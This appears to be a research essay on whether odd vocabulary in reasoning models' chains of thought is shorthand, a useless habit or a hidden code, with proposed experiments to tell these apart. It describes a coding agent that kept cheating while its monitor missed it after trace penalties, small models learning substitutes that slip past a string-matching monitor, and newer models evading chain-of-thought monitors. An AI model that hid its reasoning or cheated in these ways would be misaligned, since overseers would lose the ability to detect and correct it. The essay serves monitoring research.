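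Whether text meets the last requirement depends on who is reading. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) call reasoning steganographic to a particular monitor if that monitor can't detect it and the model needs the specific tokens. This is a weaker requirement than hiding the reasoning from an informed outsider, since a better monitor might read the same text easily. They distinguish steganographic reasoning from internalized reasoning, in which the model computes something while it writes but any other tokens would have worked as well, as when it writes rows of dots.

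### Why would a code look like gibberish?

Gibberish is a poor way to hide reasoning, because a program that counts rare words can flag "vantage illusions parted" without understanding it, and a developer can then investigate. Fluent prose would work better because it would give a monitor no reason to look closely. o3 also used "marinade" slightly more on science questions than on alignment tests, where hiding its reasoning would have been more useful. 1a3orn allows that o3 could have learned to use such words everywhere so that their frequency revealed nothing, but clearly considers this far-fetched.

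An accidental code wouldn't have to look like ordinary text. The same network writes and reads the trace, so the words only have to be useful to that network, and looking odd to everyone else doesn't affect the reward. The strangeness of o3's text is therefore evidence against deliberate hiding but not against an accidental code.

Hidden information in fluent prose is a separate problem. There may be nothing odd to notice, so the absence of gibberish doesn't rule it out. Gibberish that does appear may not mean anything. In the SPAR study, for example, readable steps already led to the answer, which left little for the gibberish to encode.

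### How could a code begin by chance?

A new signal is useless until the model both writes it consistently and reads it consistently. In the algebra example, let *q* be the probability that the model later interprets the word in the matching way. The probability that it then picks the method that hasn't failed is

chance of the right choice = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½)

| Consistency in writing (*p*) | Consistency in reading (*q*) | Chance of the right choice |
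|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The model benefits only if it both writes the two words consistently and uses them when it reads. A small accidental bias in both writing and reading gives training something to reinforce, and the incentive grows as each improves. Skaf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can teach a model to write hidden text and respond to it at the same time.

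A private code would develop slowly at first. A gain of half a percentage point is only as large as the typical chance variation in a sample of 10,000 attempts. R1-Zero's training produced 512 attempts per step, so reaching 10,000 would take about 20 steps if every attempt involved this exact choice, but hardly any would. Meanwhile, luck could favour a different word and push the model's habits the other way.

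### How could drift produce one?

Semantic drift avoids this slow start because the model already gives ordinary words the same meaning when it writes them as when it reads them. If "scoreboard" gradually comes to mean the software that grades an answer, the model's use and understanding of the word can change together, but outsiders have to notice the change and learn the new meaning. 1a3orn also imagines a model that alternates between two human languages, switching more and more often until they merge into a creole of its own.

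Small changes in what words mean can quickly make sentences harder to understand. Suppose a sentence depends on ten words and a reader knows the current meaning of 95% of the model's vocabulary. If the unfamiliar words are scattered at random, the reader will know all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the reader knows only 80%, this falls to 11%. Readers can often guess an unfamiliar word from the rest of the sentence, so comprehension would decline more slowly at first, but they have less context to guess from as more words change.

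A reader who follows the traces throughout training has a much better chance of understanding them than one who sees only the final model's. Schoen could suggest a meaning for "autop" because he had read so many of OpenAI's traces. Drift would produce a private code only if it went too far or too fast for such readers to follow, which hasn't happened with "watchers" and "scoreboard". The long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions" are harder to follow, but nobody has shown that they stand for anything.

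### Don't ordinary words already do the job?

A model can record a failed method by writing "algebra failed". It learned what those words mean from human text, before reinforcement learning began. If it writes and reads them with 99% consistency, the formula above gives a 98% chance of the right choice. A private signal could raise that by at most two percentage points, and would be almost useless while the model was learning it.

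This is roughly 1a3orn's case against a hidden channel, though without the arithmetic. 1a3orn adds that reinforcement learning seems mostly to strengthen skills a model already has, and that models struggle to reason steganographically even when researchers try to teach them. In 1a3orn's experience, terms that make no sense to anyone else are usually a sign of unclear thinking.

The commenter who had pointed out how much information a choice between adjectives can carry also doubted that requiring coherent English would help. A model would then have to choose words that satisfy the reader and still help it solve the problem, so it might end up using euphemisms. These arguments show that a model could use a hidden channel, but they don't explain why training would lead it to do so when the visible words work well.

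A better reply is that nothing in outcome-based reinforcement learning keeps those words tied to their public meanings. Sullivan and Koller's proof shows that traces can move arbitrarily far from human language without any loss of reward, and the use of "Redwood" is already far removed from the name of an organisation. 1a3orn's argument explains why a model would have little reason to build a second set of meanings alongside the ordinary ones. It is less convincing against gradual change in the ordinary meanings, because the model never has to replace a working signal with an untested one.

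The argument also assumes that training doesn't penalize the ordinary words. If it does, a model has an incentive to find others. Suppose the right choice earns a reward of 1 and writing "algebra failed" carries a penalty of 0.2. The ordinary phrase then yields an average reward of 0.78, while a private signal with 90% consistency yields 0.82.

### What happens when developers penalize visible reasoning?

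In 2025, OpenAI trained a coding agent with a penalty for traces that showed an intention to cheat. The agent completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor that read its traces missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The monitor saw only the traces, so one that also saw the agent's actions might have caught more.

The agent might have made the decision internally, or no longer needed to write it down, so the result doesn't show that it had invented a code. OpenAI still recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on traces. If users need to see a cleaned-up version, a separate model can summarize the trace without changing the original.

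Skaf and colleagues tested whether a penalty could produce reasoning that a monitor missed but the model still needed. They trained small models to multiply, follow a coin through a series of flips, and answer questions about what characters in a story think. The models earned a reward for correct answers but lost some of it if the monitor, which searched for specific strings, found any in their traces. Those strings would normally hold information needed for the task.

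The models learned to replace the forbidden strings and kept solving the problems in much the same way. On the coin task, the researchers tested whether the model relied on its replacements. When they started its trace with a fixed entry that didn't depend on the question, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they used the same opening without the entry, accuracy stayed at 98%. The drop therefore probably came from the content of the entry, not from the opening being unfamiliar to the model.

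In the story task, the penalty applied to certain characters' names. The model soon began to replace other names too, including names it had never seen in training, so it had evidently learned a general habit rather than a fixed list. Its accuracy dipped when it almost stopped using names and recovered as it learned to use substitutes. Skaf and colleagues worry that a penalty for something harmless, such as swearing, could teach a model a habit that later hides something serious, but they didn't test this.

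These replacements meet the first two requirements for a private code, at least on the coin task. They mostly fail the third, because the researchers could usually work out what the replacements meant, and the models often chose replacements already related in meaning to what they replaced. The models were small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a monitor that searches for fixed strings is much easier to get past than one that understands the text. On the coin task, only one of three final runs succeeded within six hours.

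The experiment shows a risk of penalizing content that a model needs, but it doesn't explain o3's vocabulary well. OpenAI's stated policy is not to grade traces directly, and nothing suggests that "marinade" replaced a forbidden word. However, OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

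### Can models encode their reasoning when asked?

Guo and co-authors reported in 2025 that models struggle to reason in ciphered language. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* cites this result and describes separate experiments in which models had to produce text that met certain constraints while they solved problems. If the models were translating useful reasoning into that text, the researchers would expect many transcripts to have recognizable meaning, and those transcripts to be more accurate than the apparently meaningless ones. They found little sign of this, apart from a few hand-picked cases.

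Their best guess is that meeting the constraints uses up some of the limited computation the model needs to solve the problem, especially when the constraints are unlike anything in its training. If so, an unfamiliar code would take a lot of computation to use at first, but it could take less with practice, just as reading music gets easier for a beginner.

Changing a trace on request is a simpler ability. In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that none of 13 models did this more than 15.4% of the time. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters. The models often noticed that they were failing to comply and kept failing, so they hadn't simply misunderstood. Telling them they were being monitored raised compliance slightly.

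Larger models did somewhat better, and longer reasoning reduced compliance. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell more than tenfold. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their traces was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but didn't know why control was so poor or whether it would stay that way.

It didn't stay that way for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often three models followed such instructions in traces of between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

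| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures cover only question-answering tasks and traces of similar length, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores. But matching the lengths makes the comparison between the three models fairer, since long traces are harder to control. The improvement also appeared across all eight types of instruction. The claim that leading models can barely control their traces is out of date.

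OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this kind of control. That contrasts with the OLMo result, so the effect of reinforcement learning must depend on the model or on how developers train it. The paper also reports that better text prediction and some changes to architecture improve models' ability to reason without a written trace. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. This can happen without a private code, and a model that can do more of its reasoning silently has less use for one.

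OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its traces were less likely to include incriminating information. Omitting information is different from encoding it, but a monitor that reads only the trace may fail in either case. The later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitors in some tests, according to its system card, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

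### What does a test on request show?

If a model fails to use a code when asked, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't learned one in training. A request gives the model one attempt at something unfamiliar, whereas reinforcement learning gives it many thousands and strengthens whatever works. Most adults can't change their accent when asked, but a child who moves to another country often acquires a new one without trying. Skaf and colleagues' models had only a few billion parameters, yet training taught them to avoid forbidden strings and keep reasoning, while much larger models usually failed to follow instructions of this kind.

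The OLMo result supports the same conclusion. OLMo's ability to follow instructions about its trace collapsed during reinforcement learning, the process that can make traces drift. So a model can apparently lose deliberate control over its writing while training continues to change how it writes.

A model can change how its trace looks on request without hiding anything in it, so success at this is weaker evidence of a private code than it might seem. In one published example, GPT-6 Astra alternates capital and lowercase letters throughout a physics calculation, but every step remains readable. In another, it has to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. It describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gives the correct answer. It probably remembered the answer, in which case the description contained no hidden reasoning.

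OpenAI draws a similar distinction. In its tests, Astra didn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task required, and OpenAI says the evidence suggests the model is unable to conceal such reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, counts this among several claims in the card that seem unjustified. The objection has some force, because failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than the word "unable" suggests. Even if OpenAI is right, its claim covers only reasoning hidden in ordinary prose, not a word that has openly drifted into a private meaning.

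## Which experiments would tell the three explanations apart?

No single test can tell the three explanations apart. If accuracy falls when an experimenter deletes the odd text, the text probably isn't a useless habit, but it could be shorthand or a private code. If an outsider learns to read the text, it isn't a private code, but it could still be a readable habit that the model no longer needs. An experimenter therefore needs one test of whether the model uses the content and another of whether an outsider can work it out. Other tests help rule out filler, faulty software and badly chosen readers, all of which can produce misleading results.

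### Does the text appear on a sound setup?

The easiest test comes first because it can make the rest unnecessary. The experimenter runs the same questions several times on at least two independent setups and checks whether each matches the accuracy the developer reported. Under all three explanations, the same kinds of odd text should appear on both setups. If a server fault is the cause, the odd text should appear on only one, probably with lower accuracy, as seems to have happened with Jose's copy of R1.

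DeepSeek's own service would be the best reference, but it no longer offers R1, as *r1 cot illegibility revisited* points out. Experimenters can still run the public weights themselves.

Temperature complicates the comparison. In an exchange quoted in the same post, Jose recalls that a low temperature also made illegible text rarer. Text that disappears at a low temperature could be sampling noise or a real habit made of words that the model rarely ranks as most likely. Experimenters should use the developer's recommended temperature and also report results at higher and lower temperatures.

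### What happens without the odd text?

For the deletion test, the experimenter collects several thousand traces with their answers and makes a second set with the odd text removed. One copy of the model trains on the edited set and another on the original set, for the same number of steps. Both then answer new questions. The copy trained on the original set serves as a control, because any extra training can change a model's accuracy. Retraining also lets the model adapt to the gaps, which QwQ couldn't do when Jose cut its traces.

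If the text is vestigial, the two copies should be about equally accurate. If the model used the text, the edited copy should be less accurate or write longer traces to compensate, so the experimenter has to measure trace length as well.

The proposals differ on which model to retrain. In the comments on *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Biddulph suggested the model that wrote the traces. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* suggests the model it was trained from. That first model may return to its old way of writing after a little training. The starting model doesn't write that way, but a few thousand examples may be too few for it to learn a code that took months to develop. Both copies would then do equally well even if the original model relied on the code. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the copy trained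 on unedited traces with the original model. If that copy is much less accurate, the training was too short for the test to be valid.

Small differences also take a lot of data to detect. The forecasts for this test were about whether the loss would exceed 3%. If a model gets 60% of questions right, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap requires about 4,200 independent answers from each copy. Jose's set of 100 questions would be far too small.

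A loss near zero can be misleading, because a retrained model might internally fill in the steps that the odd text used to hold. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports initial support, from a pilot study, for the idea that a model trained only on the essential parts of a trace can fill in the missing steps this way. Harder problems would help to reveal whether this is happening, because a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it out.

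A large loss can be misleading too. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, removed phrases such as "wait" and "but wait" from its training traces, and performance fell by an average of 49.1% in relative terms. These phrases contain almost no information about the problem, but they introduce second thoughts, and a model that never learns to write them may not learn to reconsider. o3 often uses "overshadow" in the same position. If deleting it caused a similar loss, the model would need the word, but perhaps only as a cue to change direction.

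### Would dots do as well?

The experimenter can train a third copy of the model on traces in which a dot replaces each odd token. If the copy trained on deletions loses accuracy and the copy trained on dots doesn't, the odd text was probably just giving the model more steps of computation, whatever its content. If both lose about the same amount, the content mattered. They have to insert the dots token by token, because many tokenizers turn a row of dots into a single token.

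*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses a version of this test on whole traces. It replaces every token in a trace with the same neutral token and uses the same closing text with both versions, so any difference in accuracy can't come from how the researchers asked for the answer. Another of its tests shuffles all the tokens in a trace. Shuffling would be useful for testing odd passages, because it ruins a sentence but should make little difference to a run of "disclaim" and "illusions" that helps only by taking up space.

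Replacing the strange text with dots can hide a small loss of content. Brauer and colleagues found that regular filler worked better than irregular filler, so the dots might let the model do more useful computation than the text they replaced, which could offset the loss.

Dots also push earlier text further back, so they would work as a context refresh. To tell this effect apart from filler, an experimenter can leave the dots in place but block the model from using its internal activity at those positions. The dots should still help if they work as a context refresh, but they would stop helping if they work as filler.

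### Would a plain-language version do as well?

In the paraphrase test, people or another model rewrite the odd text in ordinary language, and a copy of the model trains on the result. Accuracy should drop only a little if the text is shorthand, though the traces will get longer, and much more if it is a private code. Vestigial text would not affect accuracy in either form, so this test is most useful when deleting the odd text has already lowered accuracy.

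*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports a test for hidden information in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces. The traces looked normal, but the model could in principle have stored information in details such as whether a list had bullets or numbers. Training the model to use paraphrased traces didn't reduce its performance, which is evidence against a hidden code of that kind.

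Paraphrasing may destroy only part of a code, so the result gives an upper limit:

largest possible contribution of the code = accuracy lost ÷ share of the code destroyed

Suppose the paraphrased copy is 1.4 percentage points less accurate and the paraphrases destroyed at least a fifth of any code. The code could then have contributed at most 7 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be small next to the gain of more than 50 points from having a trace. The calculation assumes that losing a fifth of a code removes a fifth of its benefit. This assumption could fail because a code that repeated everything twice could lose a fifth of its symbols and still work.

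The retraining matters here too, because asking a model to divide its thoughts into blocks, even without paraphrasing them, has lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%.

Paraphrasing can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to codes. In *Shape of Thought*, a language model paraphrased human-written solutions, which brought them closer to the style of the model being trained, and performance improved. Such a gain could offset the loss of a code. To prevent that, the experimenter can paraphrase the plain passages for both copies and the odd passages for only one.

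The hardest part is making the paraphrase faithful. "Grader" is a reasonable translation of "scoreboard", but nobody can confidently translate "vantage illusions parted". Two people who have studied the traces could translate each passage separately. Where they disagree, a drop in the model's accuracy may only mean that the translation was wrong.

### Can an outside reader predict the next step?

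To test whether outsiders can recover the content, the experimenter gives a reader, either a person or another model, 1,000 traces to study, then shows them new traces that stop just after an odd passage. The reader tries to pick the real next step from four options. The other three come from other attempts at the same problem by the model that wrote the trace. In half of the items, the experimenter blanks out the odd passage. If the reader gets 75% right with the passage visible and 55% with it covered, the passage carries information that outsiders can use.

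If the strange text is shorthand, it should help readers more as they study more traces, whereas a private code should not help them however long they study. Text left over from a useless habit can help somewhat, because a useless word may still tend to come before a certain kind of step, and readers can learn that pattern. Studies with readers can therefore distinguish shorthand from a private code only after another test has shown that the model uses the text.

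The reader must also be unable to copy the answer from the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, deleted exact matches of the answer before showing a trace to GPT-4o-mini. They asked it for the answer with and without the original question, and counted the trace as sufficient if it gave the same answer both times. They acknowledge that this standard is lenient, because a trace can pass without including every step.

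A reader may fail to understand a trace only because the reader isn't capable enough. In the study of 12 open models, the small reader models had trouble with some science traces because they lacked the factual knowledge. One way to measure a reader's ability is to plant a known code in a trace and see whether the reader can break it.

Fang and Marks built a suitable model for *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, while answering in English. They tested it on 50 questions where it had to work out a person and then a state. For example, it had to give the capital of the state where the astronaut Sally Ride was born, from a question that didn't name her. In its coded traces, the model correctly named the person 73.5% of the time and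 the state 83.7% of the time.

Fang and Marks then tried to recover the English from the model's internal activity, without using the cipher. They used the logit lens, which converts the activity at a middle layer into the word it most resembles. It worked best around layer 58, where the English word was often visible while the model was still spelling out the coded one. They kept only the more confident readings and had a small model turn them into sentences. Another model judged that the sentences reflected much of the original reasoning.

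Reading the model's internal activity might reveal content that ordinary readers can't find in the written text. But ROT-13 is a simple cipher, and the model learned it from encoded versions of its own English traces. Fang and Marks warn that a code from reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly. Finding content in the activity also doesn't prove that the word on the page encodes it. Brauer and colleagues, for example, found intermediate numbers in the activity at positions where the text was just dots.

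### What if the passages trade places?

The swap test moves an odd passage from the trace for one problem to a similar point in the trace for another. If the passage is vestigial or filler, the swap should not lower accuracy. If it records something specific, such as which method failed, the model should make a matching mistake, such as abandoning a method that was working. A matching mistake is much more informative than a general fall in accuracy.

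*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applied the same idea to models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. It swapped those vectors between inputs, on the assumption that this would change the model's predictions if the vectors encode meaningful steps.

The swap can also add false information. *CRoS* (2026) raises this problem with tests that insert errors into a trace, because a model may react to the new content even if it didn't rely on the old. It instead reorders the reasoning steps without changing their content. Researchers could reorder odd passages within a single trace in the same way, but this would show only whether their position matters.

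A swap that changes nothing is also ambiguous. If "marinade" means "the first method failed" and the first method failed on both problems, the passage is still true after the swap, so the swap might change nothing even if the model uses the passage. The experimenter should therefore choose pairs of problems on which the model had different difficulties.

### Does a length penalty change the text?

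The most expensive test requires new reinforcement learning. Experimenters train several copies of a model from the same starting point, half of them with a length penalty, and save checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they count the odd words and record accuracy and trace length. They also repeat the deletion test at a few checkpoints, because a word that is useful early in training can become useless later.

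If the odd text is compression, it should spread faster under the length penalty and help the model reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens. If it is a useless habit, it should shrink, at least on problems the model has mastered. A private code could become denser, but it would have to stay unreadable and the model would still have to rely on it.

The copies without a penalty show whether the penalty created the text. If the same words appear just as early in those copies, pressure to save tokens can't have produced them.

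Yu and colleagues have shown how to follow a model's use of its trace through training. They cut the trace after each token, make the model answer, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace:

causal importance = average, over all cut-off points, of the divergence between the two probabilities

The score is zero if the probability is the same after every cut, which suggests that the model's answer was already fixed. Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, without a length penalty. The score fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Where the trace's importance and sufficiency both ended very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better. On one matrix-manipulation task, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans.

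Those plans were in readable language, so a trace can stop mattering without looking strange. Yu and colleagues also found that scores on both measures tended to be higher when traces were longer. A length penalty might therefore lower the scores just by shortening the traces, so the experimenter should compare traces of similar length.

### How well do existing measures identify known defects?

Experimenters can test their methods on models whose defects they already know. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested three measures this way in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. Each measure compares the probability of the model's answer after its normal trace with the probability after an altered one.

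Necessity removes the trace. Paraphrasability has GPT-4o-mini reword it, and Substantivity replaces it with an equally long trace from an unrelated task. Necessity is defined as

necessity = (log *p*₁ − log *p*₂) ÷ −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂)

where *p*₁ is the probability of the answer with the original trace and *p*₂ the probability without it. If removing the trace lowers the probability from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. Substantivity uses the same formula, and Paraphrasability reverses the sign, so a harmful paraphrase gives a negative score.

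The formula can exaggerate tiny changes when the model is very confident. A fall from 99.9% to 99.8% gives a score of 0.33, almost the same as a fall from 90% to 80%. Anyone using these measures should look at the probabilities as well.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think on three tasks: fixing strings of ones and zeros, calculating dates, and finding the largest island on a grid. Another model had scored below 20% on these tasks without a trace and above 90% with one. Each version received 5,000 examples per task. The healthy version learned from correct traces. The "encoded" version learned from traces in which a codebook had replaced numbers and key terms. The "internalized" version learned to write about an unrelated task before answering, and the "post-hoc" version saw the answer in the question and learned to justify it. They expected these results:

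| Version | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalized | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc | Near zero | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

Each measure generally identified the defect it was designed for. Necessity separated the healthy version from the post-hoc one, Paraphrasability separated it from the encoded one, and Substantivity separated it from the internalized one. These differences changed during training, though. The sign of encoding was clearest at early checkpoints and faded later on the island task, so a well-practised code might be harder to detect than a new one. Some other scores didn't match the predictions, and Liu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the encoded and internalized versions were hard to train without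 losing accuracy.

The test was also easier than a real case. The encoded version had the whole codebook in its prompt, and the post-hoc version could read the answer in its prompt even after the researchers removed its trace. The results are average differences between versions, so they don't show how often researchers could diagnose an individual trace correctly. The measures involve no retraining, and Liu and colleagues note that removing or replacing a trace may take some models further from their training distribution than others.

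The measures cover covert encoding fairly directly. The post-hoc category resembles the vestigial explanation, applied to a whole trace, and the internalized category corresponds to filler. No category covers compression, so shorthand would look healthy if GPT-4o-mini understood it and encoded if it didn't. Researchers would still need to test whether a better reader could follow the text.

### Combining two results

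Bayes' rule shows how far two imperfect tests can take us. Suppose an experimenter gives each explanation an equal chance at first. Deletion followed by retraining then causes a clear loss of accuracy, and afterwards a strong reader fails to learn the text. All the likelihoods in this table are invented:

| | Compression | Vestigial | Covert encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
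| Invented chance of a clear loss after deletion | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Probability after that result | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Invented chance that a strong reader fails | 30% | 95% | 90% |
| Probability after both results | 23% | 9% | 68% |

The experimenter updates each explanation's probability by multiplying it by the chance of the result under that explanation, then rescales the products so they add up to 100%. The deletion result nearly rules out vestigial text but leaves the other two explanations equally likely. The reader's failure then favours covert encoding.

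The second result would mean much less with a weak reader. If the reader failed on genuine shorthand 80% of the time, the final probabilities would be 44% for compression, 6% or 7% for vestigial text and just under 50% for covert encoding. If the strong reader had succeeded, the probability of compression would have risen to 87%.

Leaving out an explanation also distorts the result. Suppose filler starts with the same probability as the others, deleting it causes a clear loss 60% of the time, and the strong reader fails on it 95% of the time. The probability of covert encoding then ends at 44% instead of 68%, with filler at 35%. The test with dots would be the obvious next step.

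The calculation also assumes that the two tests don't share a flaw. Suppose an AI judge marks ordinary chemical notation as odd text. Deleting the notation would make the model's answers worse, and a reader who knew no chemistry wouldn't understand it. Together, the two results would look like good evidence for a private code.

### Why test each passage separately?

A single trace can contain several kinds of odd text, and testing them together can give the wrong answer even if every test works perfectly. In an invented example, a trace contains 200 tokens of clipped notes that the model needs and a reader can follow, and 800 tokens of "disclaim" repeated to no effect. Deleting all 1,000 tokens lowers accuracy by 12 points, and readers can't make sense of 80% of them, so the text seems both useful and unreadable, like a private code. Testing each kind separately shows that the whole loss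 comes from the notes.

The gibberish in the SPAR experiments appeared between readable steps of arithmetic, so this problem is realistic. The experimenter could sort passages into types, such as loops, foreign words, clipped notes and single odd words, and run the tests on each type. This would take more training runs, but the experimenter would not have to choose one explanation for the whole trace.

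Testing passages one at a time can still make an important result look useless. If the model writes the result twice, deleting either copy does no harm. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) addresses this with the idea of a *minimal core*, the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's prediction. Finding it can take many tests, since a trace with only 20 passages has more than a million possible subsets. In practice, an experimenter would have to delete passages in groups and then split the groups that matter into smaller ones.

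Retraining a model for every passage would also be impractical. Researchers could instead retrain it once on traces with random gaps, so that it gets used to missing text, and then delete different passages without further training. But this could teach the model to repeat important information or do more of its reasoning internally, which would make the original text seem less important than it was. Retraining separately for a few types of passage would show how large that effect is.
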